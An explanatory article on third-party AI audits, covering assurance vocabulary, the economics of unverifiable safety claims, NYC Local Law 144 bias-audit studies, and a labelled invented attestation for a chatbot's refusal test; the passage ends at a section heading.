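# Third-party AI audits and what their attestations prove

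## Audits, assurance and attestations: the basic terms

A third-party AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI company, or of one of its systems, by someone who is neither the company nor its customer. The examiner gathers evidence, compares it with stated criteria and signs a conclusion, called an attestation. Other people act on the attestation, usually without seeing the evidence.

Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot and says the underlying model refuses dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. A hospital wants to give the chatbot to its staff, an insurer has to price a policy covering the harm it might do, and a regulator has to decide whether the company is complying with the law. All three can try a few dozen prompts, but they cannot inspect the safeguards or the company's unpublished tests, so they must either take the company's word or find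 someone who has inspected them. techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors now require assurance evidence as part of due diligence and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover.

### The parties

Here the company is the auditee, the person who has looked is the auditor, and the hospital, the insurer and the regulator are relying parties. Accountants built their rules around the same three roles. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is their general standard for examining anything other than past financial results. It calls the auditee the "responsible party", the auditor the "practitioner" and the relying parties "intended users". The auditee may be one of the intended users, but never the only one.

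The standard also allows for an engaging party, who commissions the work, and a measurer or evaluator, who applies the criteria to the thing under examination. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) applies these roles to AI. Brown runs an AI audit firm, BABL AI, and so has a stake in the subject. The auditee can fill both roles, but a regulator could instead commission the audit of the chatbot and a specialist laboratory could run the prompts. The auditor could then examine the laboratory's work.

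"Relying party" is a wider term than "intended user", which covers only the people the auditor expects to read the report. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, warns that a report published on the auditee's website may reach readers who do not fully understand its purpose. An insurer could find an audit online that was written for hospitals and rely on it, even though nobody chose the criteria with the insurer's losses in mind.

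### From the claim to its use

An auditor tests the company's claim against criteria, using evidence, then reaches a finding and signs an opinion, which the hospital uses in making its decision.

An auditor cannot test the claim that a chatbot "refuses dangerous requests" until someone defines it more precisely. The IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. Brown makes the same point about the word "fair", which an auditor can examine only once someone has defined it as, for example, selection rates that stay balanced between demographic groups within a set tolerance. For the chatbot, a usable criterion might be that the version on sale on 1 November, with its ordinary safeguards on, refuses at least 98 percent of a fixed list of requests about chemical and biological weapons, with a written rule for what counts as a refusal.

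Criteria also have to suit the people who will use the result. The IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliability means that different auditors applying the criteria in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. Neutrality means freedom from bias, so a list made up only of requests that the company already knew its model would refuse is not neutral. Completeness is harder to achieve, because the criteria must include everything that could reasonably be expected to affect the users' decisions. A regulator might be content with a model that refuses every question about poisons, but a hospital would find it useless because its pharmacists have good reasons to ask about lethal doses. A test that counts only refusals is therefore incomplete for the hospital.

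Accountants call the quantity of evidence its sufficiency and the quality its appropriateness. More evidence may not make up for poor quality. As a rule of thumb, the IAASB ranks direct observation above inquiry, sources outside the auditee above sources inside it, and records made at the time above later recollections. An auditor who watches the refusal test run therefore has better evidence than one who interviews the engineer who ran it. Ten thousand extra transcripts that the company selected itself would add a lot to the quantity of evidence but little to its quality.

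The auditor reaches a finding by comparing the evidence with the criteria. If the company reported a refusal rate of 98 percent and the auditor finds 91 percent, the difference is a misstatement. Omitting relevant information is also a misstatement. A misstatement is "material" if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of intended users. The auditor then signs a written opinion, which usually provides either limited assurance or, with more evidence, reasonable assurance.

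The auditor has little control over the last step, which is how others use the opinion. Under the IAASB framework, an opinion about a process ordinarily covers only the period of the engagement, and the auditor does not conclude whether the process will keep working. But the hospital is buying next year's service, which falls after that period. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes auditing the companies that train the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) think that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' habits can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

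### Evaluation, verification, audit and certification

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation running it. Their examples include pre-release tests of models by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, which found safety problems that the developers then addressed. An evaluation doesn't need a pass mark, so it can measure a refusal rate of 91 percent without establishing whether that rate is good enough.

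Verification is narrower and means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies maintain for testing and certification, applies the term to claims about things that have already happened. It uses "validation" for claims about an intended future use, which a validator confirms only as plausible. Much of what the hospital wants to know is about future use, so it falls under validation, the weaker check.

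ISO/IEC define an audit as obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils requirements set beforehand. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits that include their recommendation and moderation algorithms. Writers on AI often use the word more loosely. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) counts as an audit the newsroom ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for the American justice system. The investigation reported racial bias against defendants of colour. It meets the ISO/IEC definition only if the reporters set their requirements before they began.

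Assurance is the confidence that an independent examiner's conclusion gives the people who rely on it. According to Brown, the European Commission set the level for Digital Services Act audits at reasonable assurance.

Certification produces a certificate stating that a product, process or management system meets a standard. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Such a certificate covers the management system, meaning policies, risk assessments and documentation. Brown points out that an organisation can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a biased hiring model. A certificate of this kind could give the hospital reason to think that the chatbot company has a procedure for dealing with dangerous requests, but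 the hospital would not learn from it how often the model refuses them.

Organisations that certify, test or inspect can themselves be accredited, which the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes as an assessment of whether they do this work competently, impartially and consistently. According to *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance* (Times of AI), the firm Schellman certified Anthropic, and Schellman is accredited for ISO 42001 by ANAB, a North American accreditation board. The British certifier BSI was the first to hold three such accreditations, from American, British and Dutch accreditors (BSI, 2026).

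### Whether audit and assurance are the same thing

Authors disagree about how audits differ from assurance. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) define an audit as an examination of what a system produces, mostly after release, to find out what is wrong with it. Assurance, in their account, also examines how the system is built, continues throughout its life and helps the developer improve. They tried their version of assurance on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and on a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what they call assurance. Brundage and colleagues also use "audit" in this broader sense. Their audits cover a company's governance and safety decisions, and they use "assurance" to mean what an audit provides.

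Accountants distinguish audit from assurance differently. ICAEW treats an audit of financial statements as one of several kinds of assurance engagement, and the UK government similarly treats auditing as one specialism within a wider assurance profession.

Most of this is a disagreement about labels, which a relying party can avoid by asking what the examiner looked at and when. The disagreement over whether assurance includes advisory work is more substantive. For Kim and colleagues, assurance involves continuously working with the people around a system to reduce its risks, but the IAASB does not count consulting as assurance at all. ICAEW tells auditors who give advice before an audit not to design or implement the controls, because they would later be reviewing their own work. For the same reason, an examiner who helped build the chatbot's refusal filter is a poor choice to sign an opinion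 on it, even though they may know it better than anyone else.

### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC standards classify examinations by the examiner's relationship to the thing examined. Suppose a company provides a chatbot to a hospital. If the company's staff test the chatbot, that is a first-party activity. If the hospital tests it, that is a second-party activity, because the hospital has a user's interest in the result. A third party is independent of the company and has no such interest.

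An outside examiner is not necessarily a third party. A consultant who acts for the company and under its control is still doing first-party work, and a testing firm that does the same for the hospital is doing second-party work. ISO/IEC also counts regulators who enforce consumer-protection law as second parties, because they represent the interests of users. So a regulator who tests the chatbot might not be a third party in the ISO/IEC sense, despite being neither the company nor its customer. Kim and colleagues use a much looser definition, under which an examination is third-party if the people doing it are outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. By that definition, a company's internal audit department might qualify. A hospital that hears of "third-party testing" should therefore find out who controlled the testers.

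ISO/IEC also distinguish independence (freedom from someone else's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). An auditor can be free of the auditee's control and still want a particular result, for instance because a satisfied client will hire them again next year.

### Checking a statement or measuring the subject

There are two ways to set up an audit. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor, often the auditee, has already done the measuring. The chatbot company publishes its figure of 98 percent, and the auditor examines whether that figure is free from material misstatement by checking that the sums are right, that the scorers followed the written rule, and that the model tested was the model on sale. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring, putting the requests to the model and reporting the result.

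If a company accurately reports the results of an easy test, an auditor who checks only the report's accuracy will find nothing wrong. The IAASB guards against this to some extent by requiring the auditor to be satisfied that the criteria are suitable. In a direct engagement, the company doesn't choose the test, but the auditor both takes the measurement and judges it, so no second person checks it. Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to verify the company's claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards, with auditors free to define their own metrics.

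Either kind of engagement can end in an attestation, but American accountants use "attestation engagement" for a different set of things. CAMICO, which insures accounting firms, lists examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out steps that the client has agreed to and reports the facts. For example, the accountant might report, "We submitted these 500 prompts and the model refused 455." This report contains no opinion on whether the model is safe or whether those were the right 500 prompts, and the IAASB does not class this kind of work as assurance.

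### Three things called attestation

An attestation, strictly speaking, is the auditor's signed conclusion. ISO/IEC define attestation as issuing a statement that fulfilment of specified requirements "has been demonstrated", and add that such a statement does not by itself create a contractual or legal guarantee. Their definition covers only favourable conclusions, whereas an auditor working to the accountants' standard may also sign an adverse conclusion or decline to reach one.

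"Attestation" can also mean a statement the auditee makes about itself. ICAEW writes of an "attestation statement" from the responsible party, and some contracts use similar language. "Company statement" is a safer name. ISO/IEC call it a declaration. A prominent example is the signed declaration of conformity that, as Verma and colleagues describe, the EU's AI Act requires for a high-risk system before it goes on the market. A signature can give a company statement more weight because someone can now be held to it, but no outsider has examined anything.

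In computing, an attestation (more fully, a cryptographic attestation) is instead a digitally signed record, which others can check, that particular software ran on particular data or hardware. Brundage and colleagues describe related research on chip features that would let outsiders confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below a computing threshold, without the company revealing proprietary details. For the chatbot, such a record could show that a particular test program ran on a particular model. It could not show whether the program's questions were sensible, which is a matter of judgement.

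### How the practice reached AI

Nearly all of these terms come from two older fields, financial auditing and product testing. In a financial audit, an outsider examines accounts that a company's managers have prepared and gives an opinion on them. Accountants later applied the same structure to other subjects, and the IAASB's examples include greenhouse gas statements and compliance with the law. The ISO/IEC vocabulary began as a small set of terms for certifying manufactured goods. A committee turned it into a separate standard in 2004, replacing the phrase "assurance of conformity" with "attestation". The vocabulary now applies to data, claims, people and organisations as well as products.

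AI auditing draws on both product testing and accounting. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 follow the product-testing tradition, while Digital Services Act audits follow the accounting one. Brown recounts that the European Commission benchmarked its method for these audits against ISAE 3000, after lobbying in which BABL AI took part. By Brown's account, the auditors handled procedural questions well enough, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk and followed its own policies. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because there were few established criteria and each firm had to devise its own.

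Brown, who already sells audits under the professional rules of assurance, concludes that those rules can stay largely as they are and that AI needs better criteria. Brown has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though evidence from the Digital Services Act points the same way. Brown also concedes a difficulty that better criteria would not remove. Accountants developed their ideas of sufficient evidence on subjects that mostly don't change, such as a set of accounts. But a model may refuse the same nerve-agent request ninety-nine times and answer it on the hundredth, and auditors have no settled rule for how many attempts are enough.

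## Why unverified promises lose credibility

If the hospital skips the audit because of these difficulties and takes the chatbot company at its word, it is relying on a claim that any company can make. A company that spent a year building and testing safeguards will say that its model refuses dangerous requests, and so will one that spent an afternoon on them. If both are equally likely to say it, the hospital can't use the claim to tell which kind of company it is dealing with.

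### A market in which anyone can make the claim

The economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to show what happens when buyers can't check quality. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects average quality. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who withdraw them. Average quality then falls, and so does the price buyers will offer.

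The same thing can happen with chatbots. Suppose half the companies selling them are careful and half are careless. A year's service from a careful company is worth $100,000 to the hospital and costs the company $80,000 to provide, including the safety work. Service from a careless company costs $30,000 to provide and is worth only $40,000 to the hospital because of the risk of an accident. All the companies make the same claim, so the hospital will pay no more than the average value, $70,000. A careful company would lose $10,000 at that price, so it leaves the market or stops doing the safety work. Once the hospital realises that only careless companies remain, it will pay at most $40,000. Nobody sells the careful service, even though it is worth $20,000 more to the hospital than it costs to provide.

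Now an auditor enters the market who charges $5,000, passes every careful company and fails every careless one. A careful company can pay the fee, show the attestation and charge $100,000, which leaves a profit of $15,000. The careless companies still sell at $40,000, to buyers who know these companies are careless.

In this example, careful companies can stay in business only if the auditor fails at least two thirds of the careless ones. If half the careless companies pass, only two thirds of the companies with an attestation are careful, so the hospital will pay $80,000 for an audited service. A careful company then loses $5,000 after the audit fee and leaves the market, as it did when there was no audit.

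Akerlof pointed out that guarantees and brand names can also keep good sellers in a market. They work best when buyers soon find out how good the product is. A hospital could use a chatbot for years without anyone asking it for help making a nerve agent, so the developer's good reputation would be little evidence that the chatbot's safeguards work.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that if buyers can check what a company discloses, nearly every company will disclose voluntarily, including those with mediocre results.

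Suppose four chatbot companies refuse 98, 91, 80 and 60 percent of dangerous requests. A hospital knows these four figures but not which company each belongs to. If nobody publishes, it treats each company as average, at about 82 percent. The best company therefore gains by publishing its 98. The average of the other three is then 77, so the company with 91 publishes too. The last two average 70, so the company with 80 also publishes. The hospital can then infer that the only company that hasn't published is the one with 60. Economists call this process unravelling.

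Published results help a hospital tell companies apart only if it can check the figures. Otherwise the worst company also publishes "98 percent", and every company makes the same claim. For silence to count against a company, buyers must also know that it is withholding a result, and publishing must not cost the company too much.

Buyers may not be suspicious enough of sellers who withhold information. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory game, described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player guessed the number, and the first earned more when the guess was higher. Players with low numbers often said nothing and earned more by doing so, because the guessers overestimated the withheld numbers.

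### The 2023 White House commitments

AI companies have made many promises that outsiders cannot easily check. By July 2024, sixteen companies had signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having people attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

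In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to answer that question using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, and two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. The two agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

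The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), Amazon and Meta (67 each), IBM (53), and Nvidia and Salesforce (50 each). Cohere scored 43, and Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. A zero meant only that the team had not found enough public evidence, so a company with excellent security but no published account of it would get the same score as one with no security. Seven of the eight commitments included no promise to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Similarly, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information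 with governments, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, but another company might have shared information that it was not free to disclose.

High scores are also hard to interpret. The team gave companies credit based on their own documents, so a point usually means that a company described in enough detail what it did. Eight companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound even though they make no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

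The scores therefore measure published evidence, and outsiders cannot tell how closely that evidence reflects which promises the companies kept. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilling them, and that companies publicly report what they have done.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits, and publication of their results, for software that employers and employment agencies use to screen or score candidates for jobs and promotions. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

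*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that employers must have had an independent auditor examine the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects, or gives high scores to, people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Asian women. The auditor also reports an impact ratio, which compares each group's rate with the highest rate of any group. Auditors do not need the city's approval, but they may not work for the employer or the software vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool.

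The employer must publish a summary of the audit, including the source of the data, the results for each group and the date it started using the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which characteristics the tool will assess. It can give this notice in the job advertisement, on its careers page, or by post or email. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

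Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits. If an audit finds that a tool selects women half as often as men, the law does not require the employer to stop using it, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law's supporters expected that publishing audit results would let job seekers avoid biased employers and so give employers a reason to choose fairer software.

### Why a missing notice proved nothing

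A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues looked for employers' audit reports and notices. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students covered 391 employers. After checks and follow-up emails, the team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

Some employers may not have needed an audit, even though almost all appeared to be breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If two employers use the same program to rank applicants, one that treats the ranking as the most important factor needs an audit, while one that gives the ranking and the interview equal weight doesn't. Each employer decides for itself which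 description fits, and an outsider who finds no audit on either website can't tell which employer needed one.

An employer with no notice on its website might still be following the law. It might not use such software, or it might have emailed its notices to applicants, which the law allows. The students would have missed those emails because they did not submit applications. The employer might equally have decided to ignore the law, never have heard of it, or have commissioned an audit and kept the results to itself. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York.

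Wright and colleagues call this state of public knowledge "null compliance". Their figure of 18 in 391 is not a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers were using software that the law covers. If only those 18 were, all the covered employers had published their audits, but if 180 were, only 10% had.

The unravelling argument fails here too, since job seekers don't know whether a silent employer has an audit to disclose. Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results, which may help someone suing them for discrimination. Auditors told another research team that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published reports, only nine were below 0.8, the level that American regulators commonly treat as a warning sign. Hiding bad results would produce this pattern, but the researchers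 could not prove that employers were doing so.

A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), makes the pattern less clear. It covers 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53 percent of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Most individual ratios could still be high, because an audit can contain dozens, but some organisations do publish unflattering results.

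The published audits were often weak evidence. In 83 percent of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all of these applicants had belonged to whichever group was being assessed, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28 percent if the applicants with missing information resembled the others. Employers may also use data pooled from several companies, and readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that published the audit.

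### The audit of the enforcer

Outsiders could not interpret a missing notice, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have asked the employer about it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's staff published an audit of how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. They judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, so the auditors called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring software. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI, adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer. DCI is a consultancy that sells these bias audits and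 would gain from stricter enforcement.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditor's independence or the data. The companies came from lists of organisations that had already published audits, so even a perfect review would have missed employers that had published none.

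The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It would have seen little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread, because complaints were being misrouted and it did not pursue employers that stayed silent. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. The Comptroller's staff said the law allows the department to investigate on its own initiative, but Wright and colleagues had read it as giving the department no such power.

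In August 2026, when Local Law 144 was still in force, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) warned employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. The department that enforces the law has since become more assertive. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, says the department has a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change private employers' duties. Connecticut has borrowed parts of the New York approach for a law that takes effect in October 2027, which requires employers to notify people about hiring software but does not require bias audits.

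### Whether assurance raises trust

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries for *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). About three quarters said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurance mechanisms were in place, such as an independent review board or certification. The accounting firm KPMG, which sells assurance, was a partner in the survey. Respondents were also predicting how they would react to safeguards they had not seen.

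Experiments on company reports offer more direct evidence, though they don't involve AI. In *Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (2009), Kristy Hodge, Nava Subramaniam and Jenny Stewart gave people versions of a company's environmental and social report with and without an assurance statement. Readers considered the assured information more reliable. They were most confident when a large accounting firm had given reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels.

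This doesn't show that the extra trust is deserved. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman checked websites with privacy and trust seals against independent data on which sites sent spam or spread harmful software. He found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little checking, so the seal was most attractive to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. A rival issuer with stricter requirements did better. An attestation from a lax auditor could be worse for the hospital than none, because the hospital might choose a careless company that it would otherwise have avoided.

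### Auditing as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits are often empty in this way even when auditors follow their procedures. He was writing about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could seldom judge medicine or teaching directly, so they examined the organisation's systems for controlling its own work. In his view, organisations tended to respond either by producing paperwork for the auditors and otherwise carrying on as before, or by changing the work itself to suit whatever auditors could measure. The first response made the audit a ritual that comforted outsiders.

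New York City's bias audit law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too little data from real applicants, and the city sets no requirements for the test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditor had used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. The auditor could then fill in every required table without learning anything about how the hiring tool treats real people.

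The philosopher Onora O'Neill took the criticism further in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*. She argued that constant checking against targets can damage the work it is meant to protect, because professionals start to serve the targets instead of their patients or pupils. It can also spread suspicion, since people who must document everything learn to write defensively. Publishing more information helps little if readers cannot test it.

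O'Neill did support checking, however. The lectures ask for "intelligent accountability," in which independent people with enough time and experience judge the substance of the work and report on it in terms that others can assess. The aim is to help people trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, so an audit that lowers trust in a careless company has succeeded. By that standard, the New York law is flawed because an auditor can satisfy it with invented data, not because it requires audits.

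There is also good evidence that audits can change behaviour. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken describes his experiment on road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors would certainly examine their project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4 percent. To measure theft without relying on the accounts, Olken had engineers dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate what the materials had cost. The certainty of an audit cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. However, in the audited villages more of the project's jobs went to relatives of the people running it, a form of self-dealing that was harder for auditors to object to.

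## What an auditor's written opinion states

An auditor of a chatbot company, like the auditors in Olken's villages, will examine some things and not others. A hospital that relies on the audit needs to know which things were examined, and it can usually find out only from the attestation.

The IAASB's standard ISAE 3000 requires every attestation to identify the subject, the criteria and the level of assurance. The auditor must also state who was responsible for what, summarise the work, give a conclusion, and sign and date the attestation. The conclusion is often a single sentence, and readers can learn little from it without the other elements.

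### An invented attestation, line by line

Suppose a company called Larkmoor AI sells a chatbot called Finch 2, and the audit firm Pell Ashdown has signed the following report.

> Independent limited assurance report to the directors of Larkmoor AI and the customers listed in Appendix A.

The opinion's title gives the level of assurance, and the addressee line identifies the users Pell Ashdown intended the report for. These include any hospital listed in Appendix A, but not an insurer that finds the report online. Some auditors also write that the report is solely for specific users.

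> We examined Larkmoor's statement that Finch 2, as sold on 1 November 2026, refused 98 percent of the 2,000 requests in Larkmoor's Hazard List.

The auditor's opinion covers Larkmoor's statement about one version of its chatbot, one list of requests and one day. Larkmoor could replace the underlying model on 2 November and the report would still be accurate, but it would not cover the new model.

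> We used Larkmoor's scoring rule, which appears in Appendix B. Larkmoor wrote the rule for this test, and results that depend on it may not suit other purposes.

These are the criteria. The IAASB requires the warning in the second sentence whenever the criteria were designed for a specific purpose. It also requires that intended users have access to the criteria. The hospital should read them, because if the rule counts any answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, an answer that apologises and then gives a recipe will pass.

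> Larkmoor is responsible for the statement. We are responsible for our conclusion.

The opinion shows the hospital that Larkmoor ran the test and that Pell Ashdown, the auditor, only checked the result. Pell Ashdown must also ask Larkmoor to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows about. If Larkmoor ran the test three times and reported only the best run, that confirmation would be false, though Pell Ashdown might never find out.

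> We interviewed the testing team, read its records and rescored 100 answers chosen at random, finding no errors. We did less work than reasonable assurance requires, and the assurance we obtained is substantially lower.

> We treated an error of one percentage point or more as material.

Rescoring 100 answers can't rule out an error of one percentage point, which is 20 answers out of 2,000. Suppose 58 of the answers Larkmoor scored as refusals were really harmful, making the true rate about 95 percent. A random sample of 100 would miss all 58 about one time in twenty. To reduce the chance of missing a one-point error to one in twenty, Pell Ashdown would have to rescore about 280 answers.

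The hospital can do this arithmetic only because the auditor disclosed the threshold, which the IAASB does not list among the minimum contents. The threshold may also be the wrong kind. It suits a claim about an average, but a single answer with working instructions for a nerve agent could matter more than 20 vague ones. Auditors can consider the nature of an error as well as its size, so Pell Ashdown could have treated any such answer as material.

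> We did not test requests in languages other than English, disguised requests, or versions of Finch 2 that customers have modified.

People who want dangerous instructions often disguise their requests, so this line may exclude most of the risk the hospital cares about. The IAASB's list of minimum contents has no separate entry for exclusions, so a less forthcoming auditor could describe the subject accurately and leave readers to work out what was excluded.

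> Based on these procedures and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Larkmoor's statement is materially misstated.

The written opinion is the auditor's conclusion. The IAASB requires auditors to keep it clearly separate from any recommendations or remarks that they don't intend to affect it.

> Pell Ashdown LLP, Leeds, 20 November 2026.

The signature identifies who is responsible for the opinion, which matters if someone later sues over it. Pell Ashdown may have hired a chemist to judge the answers, but it can't suggest that the chemist's involvement reduces its own responsibility. The IAASB (2026) has narrowly amended its rules on outside experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

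The report's date marks the end of the auditor's work. Pell Ashdown has to consider events up to 20 November. After that, it has no duty to look for new information, but it must respond if it learns of something that would have changed the report.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

If Pell Ashdown had given reasonable assurance, its conclusion might have read, "In our opinion, Larkmoor's statement is correct, in all material respects, according to the scoring rule." The auditor would then have been affirming that the statement was correct, whereas with limited assurance it reported only that it had noticed nothing to suggest a material error.

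An auditor who found nothing could sign the negative sentence whether the search was thorough or minimal. For this reason the IAASB considers an understanding of the work essential to understanding a limited assurance conclusion. For a relying party, the earlier description of that work is more informative than the conclusion in the last paragraph.

Limited and reasonable assurance differ in how much the auditor does and how far the auditor relies on the company's word. For limited assurance, the auditor may mostly question staff and check whether the figures look plausible, and may examine fewer items. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must understand the company's internal controls over the figure and confirm that they exist by some means besides asking the people responsible for them. At Larkmoor, this could mean watching a test run and checking that the model tested was the one on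 sale.

Even under limited assurance, if Pell Ashdown came across a hint that the figure was wrong, it would have to keep investigating until it could decide whether a material misstatement was likely.

The IAASB defines both levels of assurance in words rather than numbers. Reasonable assurance reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an "acceptably low level". Limited assurance leaves a higher risk, but it must still raise users' confidence to a level "clearly more than inconsequential". The range between these descriptions is wide, so two limited assurance reports with identical conclusions can rest on very different amounts of work. Even reasonable assurance is not proof, because the evidence behind it is usually persuasive rather than conclusive.

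An auditor can also give conclusions at different levels of assurance in the same report. Pell Ashdown might give reasonable assurance that Larkmoor ran all the tests it listed and limited assurance that it scored them correctly. If Larkmoor then advertises that it has obtained "reasonable assurance", that is true only of the conclusion about running the tests, which is the less interesting of the two.

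### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed opinions

An opinion without reservations is called unmodified, or informally "clean". An auditor modifies the opinion if the company's statement is materially wrong or if the auditor could not get enough evidence to tell. The form of the modified opinion depends on whether the problem is confined to one part of the subject or is pervasive, meaning roughly that it undermines the whole.

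| Problem | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor lacks evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion, or withdrawal |

If Larkmoor had scored the chemical requests correctly but made mistakes with a small group of biological ones, Pell Ashdown would give a qualified opinion, which accepts the statement "except for" the biological figures. If the true refusal rate were 70 percent, Pell Ashdown would give an adverse opinion, which rejects the statement. If Larkmoor refused to show its scoring records, Pell Ashdown would disclaim an opinion or resign.

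A disclaimer means that the auditor has reached no conclusion, though it is easy to misread as a finding of failure. The chatbot may still be excellent. An auditor who lacks some evidence but knows of a material error has to describe both, so that a company can't use missing records to hide the error.

Relying parties will seldom see a disclaimer. If a client limits the work in advance and the auditor expects those limits to lead to a disclaimer, the IAASB tells the auditor not to accept it as an assurance engagement unless a law requires it. An auditor who resigns partway through may also leave no report. ISAE 3000 binds auditors, not their clients, so it doesn't oblige a company to publish an adverse opinion, and the hospital may see no report.

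In one unusual case, an auditor can give a clean opinion even though a figure is wrong. Suppose Larkmoor's statement admits that its figure of 98 percent is materially wrong and explains why, so that the statement as a whole is accurate. Normally the auditor must still qualify or reject the figure directly. But if the contract specifically calls for an opinion on the statement, the auditor gives an unqualified opinion and adds a paragraph drawing attention to the admission. A reader who only skims the report for the word "except" will miss the problem.

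### Which criteria an auditor can accept

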